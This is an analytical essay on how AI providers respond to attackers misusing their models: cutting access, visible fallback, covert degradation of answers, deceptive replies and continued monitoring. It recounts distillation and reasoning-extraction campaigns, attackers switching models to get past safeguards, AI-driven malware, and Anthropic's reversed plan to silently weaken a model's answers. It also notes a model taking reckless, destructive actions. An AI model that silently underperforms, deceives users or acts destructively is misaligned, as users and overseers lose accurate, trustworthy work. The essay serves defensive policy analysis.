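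The October report, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Iranian operators used seven fake journalist identities to place nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, the month in which OpenAI announced the bans (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). These figures show how far the campaign got, but not whether the bans stopped it. OpenAI thought that both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier, so the operators could presumably carry on without ChatGPT.

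Anthropic's risk scores combine the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. The share of actors scoring medium or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year, though better detection may explain part of the increase. The researchers state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. The scores are useful for deciding whom to investigate first, but a high score on a banned account doesn't measure how much harm the ban prevented.

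Providers could publish more useful numbers, such as how long an attacker had access before the cut-off, how many intrusions continued afterwards, and how soon the same operator reappeared. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, for example, dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. A provider facing the 500 machines could go further by counting the failed requests and watching for the same prompts under other keys.

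Suddenly cutting off access could also cause harm. PROMPTLOCK, a proof-of-concept ransomware program, uses a model to write the scripts that encrypt a victim's files. If such a program also needed the model to decrypt them, revoking its API key could leave a victim unable to recover the files even after paying. An agent that loses access while changing a live database might leave the data inconsistent. An attacker could also design malware to delete files whenever its API requests fail.

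These dangers are mostly hypothetical, and the provider has to compare them with what the attacker would do if it waited. If ransomware has encrypted 2,000 of 10,000 files, stopping it may make those 2,000 harder to recover, but it spares the other 8,000. Interrupting PROMPTSTEAL would at worst leave some copied documents in a folder on the victim's computer. Microsoft's detailed analysis of SesameOp describes no destructive response to a lost connection. Intruders also lose connections for ordinary reasons, and victims can hardly rely on them to clean up after an attack.

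An investigator who has the malware can check what it does when a request fails. Without specific evidence of a destructive trigger, the provider should not delay the cut-off. The main exception is an agent that may be operating physical equipment. At one energy company, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could control the current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. If an agent were changing the current, it would be worth spending a few minutes trying to reach the company before cutting the agent off.

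### The duty not to supply an attack

The fourth premise doesn't depend on the other three. If the attacker can switch to another model within a minute, cutting access may prevent very little, but the provider at least stops taking part in the attack. One objection is that this only keeps the provider from being complicit, and that victims may be worse off if the attacker moves to a company that never looks for abuse. That could be true in a particular case, but leaving access open for this reason works badly as a general policy, because every provider can make the same excuse, and if they all do, the attacker never has to switch.

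However, the duty requires less than a ban. It applies once the provider knows an attack is happening, and one automated flag that is right about 1% of the time is not enough to know that. The duty is also only to stop helping the attacker, so a provider that can reliably refuse every malicious request meets it even if the account stays open.

### What the attacker learns

When an API key stops working, the attacker learns that somebody has probably noticed, and roughly when. The attacker may then switch accounts, destroy evidence or hurry to finish the theft. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report already had agents that checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. The group could test its accounts in much the same way.

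An attacker can learn more from repeated refusals than from a ban. One AI company sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, and the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Closing its accounts early in the experiment would have left it with fewer results to learn from. A provider that has linked several accounts to one attacker should also close them all together, because an attacker who loses them one at a time can compare the banned accounts with the ones still open and work out what exposed them.

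Before cutting access, the provider should save whatever the attacker could delete. The SesameOp malware deleted commands from the OpenAI account after collecting them. It also created a storage area named after each infected machine, so the account held a partial list of victims. Copying such records should delay the cut-off by only minutes.

The provider can also keep gathering information about the attack after it revokes the key. Malware with a hard-coded key may continue to send requests even though they fail, and the provider can log their arrival times and network addresses. In the example of the 500 machines, those addresses could help locate the victims, except where the malware connects through a proxy.

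## Serving weaker answers, openly or silently

A provider that isn't sure enough to cut off access can keep answering but give the sender less help. It can do this openly, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do with many risky requests, or without telling anyone.

### Ways to give less help

The mildest response is to delay the answer. When a request to certain GPT-5.6 models looks risky, OpenAI may run an extra automated check before releasing the answer, which arrives late but unchanged if it passes. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then shows a message that the check can take extra time. If an account sends many risky requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may check all its requests for a while, including those on other subjects.

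A provider can also withhold tools. The cloud version of Codex runs in a container on OpenAI's machines, with internet access off by default, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI could keep internet access off for a flagged account, but it couldn't do this for an agent whose tools run on the attacker's own computer.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic and Google generally give customers only a summary of that reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training a rival model. Since every customer gets the summary, the provider doesn't have to identify the attackers.

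Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes how visible fallback works for cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, but it lacks some of the safeguards and is only for vetted partners. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity across all of Fable's traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier model. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the request. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to the latest Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user sees which model answered.

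On the API, Anthropic by default blocks the request and returns an error that gives the category of the problem. Developers can opt in to an automatic fallback to a weaker model, and the response then records the switch. An attacker's program will usually get an error, unless the attacker has opted in to the fallback. Even then, there may be no human to read the record of the switch. Malware like PROMPTSTEAL, which runs whatever commands it receives, would run the weaker model's commands too.

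A mistaken fallback usually does little harm to an innocent user. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical command-line work, Fable fell back to Opus in 20.9% of attempts and scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5. In ordinary use, fallbacks occur in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions, according to Anthropic's figure in Natural 20's *Mythos 5 just got released*.

For silent degradation, a provider could switch models and hide the switch, but it can also weaken the model that the customer asked for.

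### How to weaken a model without replacing it

Anthropic has named three methods. The simplest is prompt modification, in which the provider changes the customer's text or adds instructions to it before the model processes it, such as an instruction to explain a subject only in general terms.

The second uses steering vectors. As a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a subject or a kind of behaviour. If *h* is the list at some point in the calculation and *v* is the direction, the provider can replace *h* with

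*h* + *av*

where *a* sets how hard to push. A negative *a* pushes the model away from the behaviour. The model itself doesn't change, so the provider can apply the push to one request and leave it off for the next.

The third, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. A common version adds a correction to a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 17 million in all. The correction is built from two grids of 4,096 by 8, which together contain about 65,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A provider could train the correction to make the model worse at one subject and apply it only to flagged requests.

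Making a model slightly worse at only one task is hard, and the attempt may cause it to malfunction more generally. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of its silent safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures.

### OpenAI's rerouting

OpenAI was sending suspicious requests to a different model several months before Fable's release. OpenAI warned in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published on 5 February, that it might automatically route requests with elevated cyber risk from that model to the less capable GPT-5.2. Users who thought OpenAI had misjudged them could report the mistake or apply to its program for verified security professionals.

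The policy was therefore public, but a user might still not know when it applied. A week later, a Codex customer posted *Ask HN* (2026) on the forum Hacker News, reporting that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The customer turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. This is one person's account, but it describes something between visible fallback and silent degradation, because users could identify the model if they knew where to look.

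*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by April, Codex was showing a notice when it switched models. OpenAI could also reroute all requests from an account after repeated flags.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI lets users choose whether to switch to a weaker model. Users who don't want to wait for the extra safety check may get the option to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, and OpenAI promises that this control will not silently switch models. For the specialised cyber models in its API, OpenAI describes errors and temporary loss of access, but no rerouting.

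### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic said Fable would fall back to Opus in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It promised to inform users whenever this happened. But the 319-page system card described a fourth safeguard that the announcement left out. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the release, quotes in full the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced.

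The fourth safeguard covered "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples included building the systems that train such models and designing AI chips. Fable would keep answering these requests itself rather than hand them to another model, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness through methods such as the three described above, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It did not estimate how much of that traffic would be affected by mistake.

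Anthropic said it worried that Fable would speed up other developers, who might build models as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. But the companies most willing to break that rule were the ones Anthropic least wanted to help, so it decided to enforce the rule with technical measures.

The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions from researchers who often disagree about AI policy. Some objected mainly to the restriction. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was letting itself use the best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else who tried. Others objected to the secrecy, including Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and called it "appalling" to lose access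 in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the covert approach "shockingly hostile" (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5*). The software developer Simon Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals (Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*).

Anthropic reversed the decision on 10 June, one day after the release. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. The company kept the restriction itself. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the company's additional reason for it, which was to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to erode the American lead in advanced chips and the software that runs on them. The reversal addressed the complaint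 about secrecy but not Howard's. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, makes the same distinction, accepting that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to limit this work but calling the original approach "a serious mistake".

Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It didn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a silent limit can target a single skill and leave the rest of Fable intact, whereas a fallback replaces the whole model. A visible boundary is also easier to probe, so the provider may need to make it cover more requests.

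The arguments about feedback and false positives apply both to Anthropic's silent safeguard against suspected competitors and to intrusions, but a bad answer can do much more damage in an intrusion. Nobody's computer was under attack in the competitor case, and a researcher whose answers were wrongly weakened might waste a week on poor code. During an intrusion, code the model writes may run on the computer of someone who has never dealt with the provider.

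### Is secrecy worth it?

The best argument for secrecy is that attackers can learn from a visible block exactly which requests failed. They can then keep changing their approach until the blocks stop, as the company that sent Claude over 12,000 test requests tried to do. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that a slightly worse answer is a much less useful signal than an error message.

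Anthropic's visible safeguards for cybersecurity have held up fairly well. In an internal test, an automated attacker tried to get several Claude models to complete short hacking tasks and could go back and try again whenever it was blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, but only 5% with Fable. In a public contest on very similar safeguards, roughly 100,000 attempts produced two successes on individual tasks and no method that worked across all of them. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute had more success, getting answers to single offensive cybersecurity questions within hours. Two more days' work sometimes got them through several steps of an attack.

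These tests don't include a silent version for comparison, so secrecy might have helped further. But the essay raises the question of why, if secrecy is so useful, Anthropic did not use it for cybersecurity, where the danger seems greater.

Secrecy also works only until the attacker notices. One commenter on the essay predicted that a well-funded adversary would soon learn to recognise weakened answers and treat them as refusals. Another doubted that someone who had never seen Fable's full ability could recognise them. Both may be right, depending on the task. An intruder who asks for a script to log in to a server will know within seconds whether it works, but one who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in a program, and gets none, can't easily tell whether the model is weakened or the program is secure. They can ask another company's model to check, as the French-speaking hacktivist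 did with other findings.

That example also shows how silent degradation can harm defenders, who ask models to find vulnerabilities too. If a provider secretly weakens the search, a hospital's security team may conclude that its software is safe when it isn't. If the provider discloses the fallback, the team knows to use another tool or apply for verified access. Since most flags on rare attacks are false alarms, a provider that silently degraded every flagged request would mislead far more defenders than attackers.

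Users also can't report a mistake they don't know about. One reader of the essay described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published paper. The reader would not have noticed without the message, because the work was still good.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the provider is extending the system to new subjects. If answers get worse, users may suspect a wider safeguard, a faulty update or an unusually hard problem. A silent safeguard can also affect many people whose answers are normal. Anthropic's 0.03% estimate did little to reassure the AI safety researchers whom the essay's author knew. Their work was similar enough to frontier development that they couldn't tell whether the safeguard applied to them, so they hesitated to use Fable at all.

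The greater precision of silently weakening answers matters less during an attack. Precision lets innocent users keep most of a model's abilities when a classifier wrongly flags them, but a provider that is confident it is dealing with an intruder has no reason to preserve the quality of the intruder's other answers.

### When the attacker wants training data

The argument for silent degradation is stronger against illicit distillation, in which a company trains its own "student" model on another model's answers. Training on weakened answers produces a weaker student, and the company may not find out until it has spent money on the training. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google uses real-time defences "that can degrade student model performance". In one campaign, someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to extract its full reasoning. Google says it recognised the attack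 in real time and protected the reasoning.

Google doesn't explain how these defences work, whether it tells the users affected, or how much worse the student models become. Summarising the reasoning could alone make a student model worse, so the statement doesn't prove that Google secretly spoils answers.

Weakened answers can reach innocent people. Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. The customers thought Moonshot's own Kimi model was answering. If Anthropic had silently weakened those answers, it would have harmed these customers as well as Moonshot, which was copying Claude.

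A determined customer blocked by safeguards can turn to other models, as Zhipu did when it tried to extract hacking skills. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers built practice challenges from public data on software vulnerabilities and tried to collect leading models' solutions before Zhipu released its GLM 5.3 model. After giving up on Fable, they collected answers from the other American company's model and used the older Claude model, Opus 4.6, mainly to grade them.

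The researchers were right that Opus 4.6 had weaker safeguards than Fable. According to Anthropic's system card, Opus 4.6 has no safeguards that block cybersecurity requests. A provider that falls back to a weaker model, or leaves one available, needs to know what that model will do for an attacker. If an account keeps triggering the safeguards, the provider should restrict its access to older models as well.

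A silent system might have kept Zhipu collecting poor data for longer, though Zhipu was grading the answers it collected and would probably have caught some of the bad ones.

### A weaker model in a live intrusion

Whether a fallback slows an intruder depends on the task. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without safeguards, which shows what an attacker would lose by being moved from Fable to Opus 4.8. OpenAI compared GPT-5.3-Codex with GPT-5.2, its fallback, and the security company Irregular ran further tests on both:

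| Test | Stronger model | Fallback model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing working exploits for Firefox (Anthropic) | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Reproducing known vulnerabilities (Anthropic) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Simulated intrusions with results for both models (OpenAI) | 10 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Network attack challenges (Irregular) | 86% | 100% |
| Evading detection (Irregular) | 53% | 53% |

OpenAI's headline figures for the simulated intrusions, 80% and 47%, make the gap look wider. But OpenAI lists no GPT-5.2 results for four of the 15 scenarios and seems to have counted all four as failures in the 47%. A pass also required only one success in 16 attempts, so the scores are a poor measure of speed or reliability. Irregular's comparison is rough because it ran the two models with different software, but it shows no sign that GPT-5.2 is much worse at attacking a network.

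The fallback seems to remove most of the ability to write difficult exploits, but much less of the ability to carry out a routine break-in. The seven scenarios that GPT-5.2 passed included exploiting a web application, stealing credentials and moving to other machines. Many real intrusions need nothing harder. The three-hour ShinyHunters takeover, for example, began with a single stolen token. Every cyber case in Anthropic's 2026 misuse report involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, so a fallback from Fable to Opus would have left those intruders with the kind of model they were already using.

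The fallback may also come late. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. That is fairly early in an attempt that could last 300 turns, but in a real intrusion the stronger model could do a lot in 27 turns.

A weaker model may also make more mistakes on the victim's computers. Suppose an intrusion takes 100 successful commands, and the agent retries any that fail. If 98% of the stronger model's commands work, it will need about 102 attempts. If 94% of the weaker model's commands work, it will need about 106. The intrusion takes only 4% longer, but the number of failed commands rises from about two to about six. Most failures will be harmless, but one might overwrite a file or crash a service. Serving a weaker model helps the victim much more if the attack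 includes a step that the model can't do at all, such as writing a difficult exploit.

It isn't clear that weaker models are more destructive overall. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often got partway to controlling the program but failed to finish. On a live server, a similar failure might crash something, but it might also alert the defenders. More capable models can be dangerous in other ways. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. None of these tests measured how much accidental damage each model would do to a victim's systems.

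This uncertainty is a reason not to weaken answers once the provider knows an intrusion is under way. A refusal sends no new commands to the victim's machine, whereas a weaker model still sends commands that may be good enough for the attacker, even if the provider expects them to be worse. If the provider deliberately makes a command wrong, it is giving a false answer rather than a weaker one.

Visible fallback is more useful before the provider knows whether a user is an attacker. The provider can use it on a single doubtful request within seconds, with little disruption to an innocent user, and keep its strongest model away from a possible attacker while somebody investigates the account.

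Delay may be even better for a suspicious agent session. If an agent needs 200 answers one after another, an extra minute on each adds three hours and 20 minutes, longer than the whole ShinyHunters takeover. Delay doesn't change the agent's commands, so it doesn't add mistakes. But an attacker can run several agents at once, and an extra minute per answer barely slows malware like PROMPTSTEAL, which needs only two answers. The delay is also wasted unless a reviewer uses it to decide whether to cut off access.

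## Serving false answers

A provider can also send an attacker a deceptive response, which is an answer that the provider knows is false and hopes the attacker will rely on. This differs from a refusal, which makes it clear that no help is coming, and from silent degradation, in which the answer is worse than it could be but still an attempt at the task. It also differs from a model's ordinary mistakes, which the provider doesn't know about. Language model users expect some wrong answers, so an attacker may take a deliberately false one for an ordinary mistake.

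The provider may want to waste the attacker's time, mark what the attacker takes so that somebody can trace it later, or make the attack fail. Marking is the gentlest, since a marked answer can still be correct. Security teams have tried all three on their own networks for decades.

### The Berferd case

In January 1991, an intruder tried to use a well-known flaw in mail software to get the password file from AT&T Bell Laboratories' internet gateway. Bill Cheswick, who worked on the gateway, had a fake password file ready as bait. Anyone who cracked its passwords would read "why are you wasting your time". Cheswick mailed the file to the intruder, and it led to a victim he hadn't known about. Five days later, a system administrator in France wrote to say that an intruder had broken into an account there and left the file in it.

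That evening the intruder, whom Cheswick nicknamed Berferd, tried to add an account to the gateway, and Cheswick pretended that it had worked. *An Evening with Berferd* describes how he simulated the computer by hand, reading each command and deciding what the machine would have done. To keep his responses consistent, he made seven "decisions" about the machine that night, including that it was badly run and so slow that mail could take all night. The next day he contradicted one of them by sending the intruder error messages that the imaginary machine wasn't supposed to send.

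Cheswick wanted to waste more of Berferd's time than his own, and admits he failed. When Cheswick got tired, he shut down the gateway to keep up the pretence, but after half an hour he decided that Berferd wasn't worth holding up a night's mail. Later that night, Berferd tried to erase every file on the machine. Cheswick thought that the machine's odd behaviour had confused Berferd and that he wanted to cover his tracks. The command did nothing on the imaginary computer, but Berferd had used it successfully on real ones.

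Cheswick and his colleagues then built a "Jail", a closed-off environment full of tempting files, where they could record what Berferd typed. They learned which programs he looked for and could give their logs to sites he attacked. But Wietse Venema, at Eindhoven University, identified him by tracking down a group of Dutch hackers. Cheswick concluded that the Jail was "not worth the effort", because it was too hard to get right and never quite secure. He recommended instead a throwaway machine with real security holes and a second machine to record the traffic.

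A honeypot is a system with no ordinary use, so anyone who touches it is suspect. *SoK* (Bridges and Mitchell, 2025) describes the old problem that a honeypot is hard to make convincing without also making it risky to run. Language models could help by faking a computer's replies, so that a person doesn't have to.

A model provider is in a weaker position than Cheswick because it controls only the model's answers, not the machine the intruder is exploring. If the model falsely says that a server holds no customer records, the intruder's agent can list the files and find them.

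### How well decoys work

The best evidence on human attackers comes from the Tularosa study, in which professional red-teamers (penetration testers) spent a day attacking a simulated network of 50 real machines. For some of them, the researchers added 50 decoys that looked real in a scan but that nobody could break into. They also told some participants that there might be deception on the network, whether or not there was any. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results for 123 people:

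| Condition | Successful exploits reported, on average | Alerts for attacks on real machines through one well-known Windows flaw, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| Warning only | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys only | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 1.9 | 0.87 |

When decoys were present, 52% of the commands that included a machine's address included the address of a decoy. The warning seems to have made the decoys more effective, but the warning alone had no statistically significant effect. The participants had only a day and faced no consequences, so real intruders may be more patient and more careful. *The Moonraker Study* (Shade, Rogers and colleagues), a separate experiment, found that deception on the computers themselves stopped people from completing a data theft.

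Decoys can also fool AI agents. In a small trial in *Perry* (2025), an attacking agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten attempts without decoys and in none of ten with any of three decoy strategies. The difference in thefts could easily be chance, but about 90% of the agent's commands went to the decoys, which is harder to attribute to chance.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which a model read a web application's source code and planned decoys for it. Once a visitor fell for a decoy or attacked in a way the plan predicted, a router sent all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. When Claude Opus 4.8 was the attacker, this cut break-ins on the real application from 26 of 40 tasks to 5. With ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies have used, break-ins fell from 20 of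 40 to none, though only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 new tasks, ARTEX's break-ins fell from 15 to none, but it successfully attacked the copy in 12, so the defence had mostly moved the attacks somewhere harmless.

The study didn't test what would have happened if the router had blocked the same visitors instead. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) made this kind of comparison, with a small model attacking a web service that leaked a real key. The attacker stole the records in all 20 sessions when the leak was open. Closing the leak stopped it in all 20, and so did replacing the real key with a fake one. The fake key had the advantage of exposing the attacker in 19 of the 20 sessions, and the system then cut the attacker off.

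Decoys are good at detecting intruders, but a provider considering a false answer already thinks it has found one, which weakens the case for deceiving attackers. Attackers can also learn to look for deception. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) found in *Rouxii* that AI agents correctly identified 19% of honeypots, and 97% once they were told how to recognise them.

### False answers from the model itself

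In the studies so far, the defenders put decoys on their own systems. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a provider's false answer. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, and automated jailbreaks rewrite the request until one version works. Whenever the model refused, their system replaced the refusal with a reply that looked like the forbidden answer but contained nothing useful. The attacking program counted the reply as a success and stopped.

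They also tested an ordinary filter on the model's output, which makes it possible to compare deception with blocking. For GPT-4.1-mini, averaged over two strong attack methods and four sets of harmful requests, the results were:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None added | 89% |
| False answers | 33% |
| Output filter | 30% |
| Both | 19% |

The false answers worked about as well as the filter, and using both worked better than the filter alone. But these attacks stop when another model judges that the text looks harmful, whereas an intruder who receives a false command can run it and see that it doesn't work.

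The system also deceives people whose legitimate requests the model refuses by mistake. A security researcher with such a request would get a convincing false answer instead of a refusal. Zhao and colleagues say that the system doesn't make the model less useful, but they measured this with an instruction-following test, which presumably contains few requests that a model would refuse.

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed mainly to waste attackers' time with vague or evasive replies that seem to make progress. The paper reports that the system more than doubled a measure of the resources attackers consumed. This is less useful during an intrusion if the attacker is using a stolen key, because the key's owner pays for the extra requests. Malware also won't give up out of boredom, as a person might.

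### Marking copies and Claude Code's fake tools

When the attacker wants training data, the provider may be able to mark its answers. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes earlier research in which model owners planted hidden patterns that they could later detect in a copy of the model. Marking should do little harm to honest customers if the answers are otherwise correct, but it only helps the owner prove the theft afterwards. The paper's own method is meant to interfere earlier by steering the attacker towards decoy knowledge.

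Anthropic seems to have considered something harsher. In March 2026, it accidentally exposed the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code (Fortune, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the leak and blamed a mistake someone made in packaging the release, according to *Inside Claude Code*. In the leaked code, alex000kim (2026) found a setting that makes Claude Code send Anthropic's servers a request to add fake tool definitions to the model's instructions. A tool definition describes an action the model can request, such as reading a file. If a rival trained its model on recordings of these sessions, that model might learn to call tools that don't exist.

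The leak shows that Anthropic wrote the code for this request, but not that it ever used fake tools on customers. A remote switch controls the setting, and it is off by default in the code quoted in LocoreMind's *Claude Code's Anti-Distillation System* (2026). The servers would create the fake tools, so the leaked code can't show what they look like or whether they ever made a rival's model worse.

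The quoted code doesn't check whether the user is suspected of copying. Unless Anthropic turned the switch on only for particular accounts, honest customers would get the fake tools too, and Claude might waste a step trying to use one. That harm is small, and much less than a false command could do during an intrusion.

### When malware runs whatever it receives

Deception is most tempting against PROMPTSTEAL, because the malware runs the model's commands without checking them. The provider could send back an empty reply, a harmless command, a command that warns the victim, or one that disables the malware.

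If the provider sends an empty reply, the malware has no command to run and collects nothing. An error message would also stop that command, but malware that carries spare API keys might respond to an error by trying the next key, whereas it might accept an empty reply and carry on. The attackers would probably notice before long, because the malware's uploads would arrive without any documents. An honest customer who received empty replies would probably notice too, because a program that expected a command would have nothing to run.

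A harmless command, such as one that only prints a line of text, might keep the malware busy for longer because it would seem to succeed, but for the same reason it would be worse for an honest customer. Suppose the request came from an administrator backing up documents. The backup program runs the command, gets no error and reports success, but it has copied nothing. The administrator may find out months later, when a disk fails and the company needs the files.

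A provider could warn a victim it can't identify by returning a command that displays a message on the victim's screen. But a warning from a stranger might look like a scam, and on a server there may be nobody to read it. It could also alert the attacker. If the provider mistakes a legitimate request for an attack, the customer's software could display alarming messages on every employee's computer.

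Disabling the malware would help the victim most, but it is also the most dangerous option. PROMPTSTEAL came in several disguises, and its requests don't include the program's file name or location. The provider would have to write a command for a machine it can't inspect. A command that worked as intended on 98% of 500 infected machines would do something else on the other ten, such as stopping a program that a hospital needs. Removing the malware could also destroy evidence while leaving the intruder another way in. If the request came from an honest customer, the command might delete the customer's own software.

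| Reply | Effect on the attack | Harm if the sender is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Stops this request, but may trigger a spare key | A visible failure |
| Empty reply | Stops this request, perhaps without triggering a spare key | A failure that the customer will probably notice |
| Harmless command | Same, and may fool the malware for longer | Work that seems to succeed but doesn't |
| Warning to the victim | May lead the victim to act | False alarms on other people's computers |
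| Disabling command | May stop the malware | Lost software or data |

A provider that sends a warning or a disabling command deliberately changes what a stranger's computer does without the owner's permission, and may breach computer-misuse law. It also acts without court approval, which authorities have obtained before sending commands to infected machines. Even the harmless command runs on the stranger's computer, though it changes nothing there.

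A provider that deceives only senders whose prompts exactly match the malware's could still deceive innocent people. Google Threat Intelligence Group printed PROMPTSTEAL's two prompts in its public report, so a student, a journalist or a company testing its antivirus software can now send the same words. A matching prompt sent with a key from a malware sample would be better evidence, but those keys were stolen, so their owners may be using them too.

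An error is therefore usually the better reply. If the provider can revoke all the malware's keys at once, the malware has no spare key to switch to. If the malware downloads new keys and the provider can't find them all, the provider could consider an empty reply, which might delay the malware by a few hours.

### Is it right to deceive an attacker?

The ethical argument for deception is that an attacker is not owed truthful help, that false answers prevent harm, and that the provider can limit those answers to attackers.

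Nobody owes an intruder help, but that only justifies refusing to answer. Lying is justified only if the intruder has also lost the ordinary right not to be deceived. This is plausible when the lie protects someone from a theft in progress. But PROMPTSTEAL receives its answers on the victim's computer, and the victim has not given up any rights.

Whether deception prevents harm depends on what the provider would do otherwise. A false answer is clearly better than a working command for stealing documents, but its advantage over an error is small or unproven. It may also make things worse, as when the intruder Berferd, confused by a machine that kept behaving strangely, tried to erase it. An intruder confused in the same way by a provider's false answers might try to erase a victim's real computer.

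The argument is weakest where it assumes that only attackers will get the false answers. In the earlier example of 10 million sessions, a provider that deceived everyone still under suspicion after two checks would lie to about 100 honest customers and about 86 attackers. It would need a third independent check to reduce the number of honest customers deceived to about one.

Experiments with decoys don't show that this kind of accuracy is easy. Roh and colleagues ran an automated visitor through their defended applications 117 times, and the router never mistook it for an attacker. But the visitor only followed links, while real customers also log in, search and upload files. If the router had misjudged a customer, that customer would have stayed on the fake copy, because the router never sends anyone back. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key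 picked up the fake one, used it and lost access. Honest agents don't always behave as their owners expect, so strange behaviour from an agent is weaker evidence of an attack than strange behaviour from a person.

Even if the provider has correctly identified the attacker, its false answers may reach other people. The customers whose requests Moonshot passed to Claude, for example, would have received any lies meant for Moonshot. An invented network address or password may also belong to somebody, and an attacker who thinks it is real will try to use it. Ghifiardi avoided this by using only internal addresses and addresses reserved for documentation. A provider improvising false answers during an attack would need similar precautions.

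Serving false answers could also reduce other customers' trust. The backlash over Claude Fable 5 was about answers that Anthropic planned to make less useful, and deliberate lies would presumably alarm customers more. Publishing the policy would be more honest and, judging by the Tularosa study, might make the deception work better on attackers. But in that study, some participants who had been warned about deception blamed it for their failures when there wasn't any, and one complained that "This network was filled with deception". Honest customers who knew that the provider sometimes lies could likewise blame deception for any puzzling answer.

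People responding to a break-in would have the most reason to worry about false answers. They paste malware into a model, ask what it does and request commands to run on infected machines, so their requests look a lot like an attacker's. They also need correct answers quickly. If they get a false answer that a malicious file is safe, they may leave the intruder in the system.

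## Continuing to serve in order to watch

In monitored service, a provider keeps answering a known attacker to learn about the operation, such as which other accounts belong to it, what tools it uses and whom it is attacking. The answers are as good as before, so the attacker has little reason to suspect anything, but the attack continues with the provider's help.

Monitored service begins when a provider has enough evidence to cut off an attacker's access and decides not to. Outsiders can't easily tell it from late detection. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for roughly three weeks, for example, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the company knew and let them carry on. A provider doesn't need to keep serving an attacker to study old logs, because it can do that after a ban. It can avoid admitting that it has enough evidence by telling itself that it isn't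 quite sure yet, so it should record when the evidence became strong enough to revoke a key.

### What waiting can buy

Intelligence gain-loss means comparing what a defender learns by leaving an adversary's channel open with the harm the adversary does meanwhile. A provider that cuts off an intruder on Monday never sees what the intruder would have revealed on Tuesday, but if it waits until Tuesday night, the intruder may have broken into another company by then.

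Chad Greene, Facebook's director of security, explained how its security team made this choice (Facebook, 2018). The team usually avoided anything that might tip off the people behind a campaign while it was still learning about the campaign, and took the campaign down once its analysis turned up little new. It was more patient with sophisticated actors, who are good at covering their tracks, than with amateurs, whom it expected to find again if they came back. Facebook's *Taking Down More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (2018) adds that the company had investigated some campaigns for many months, and that removing them too early would have made it harder to coordinate with law enforcement.

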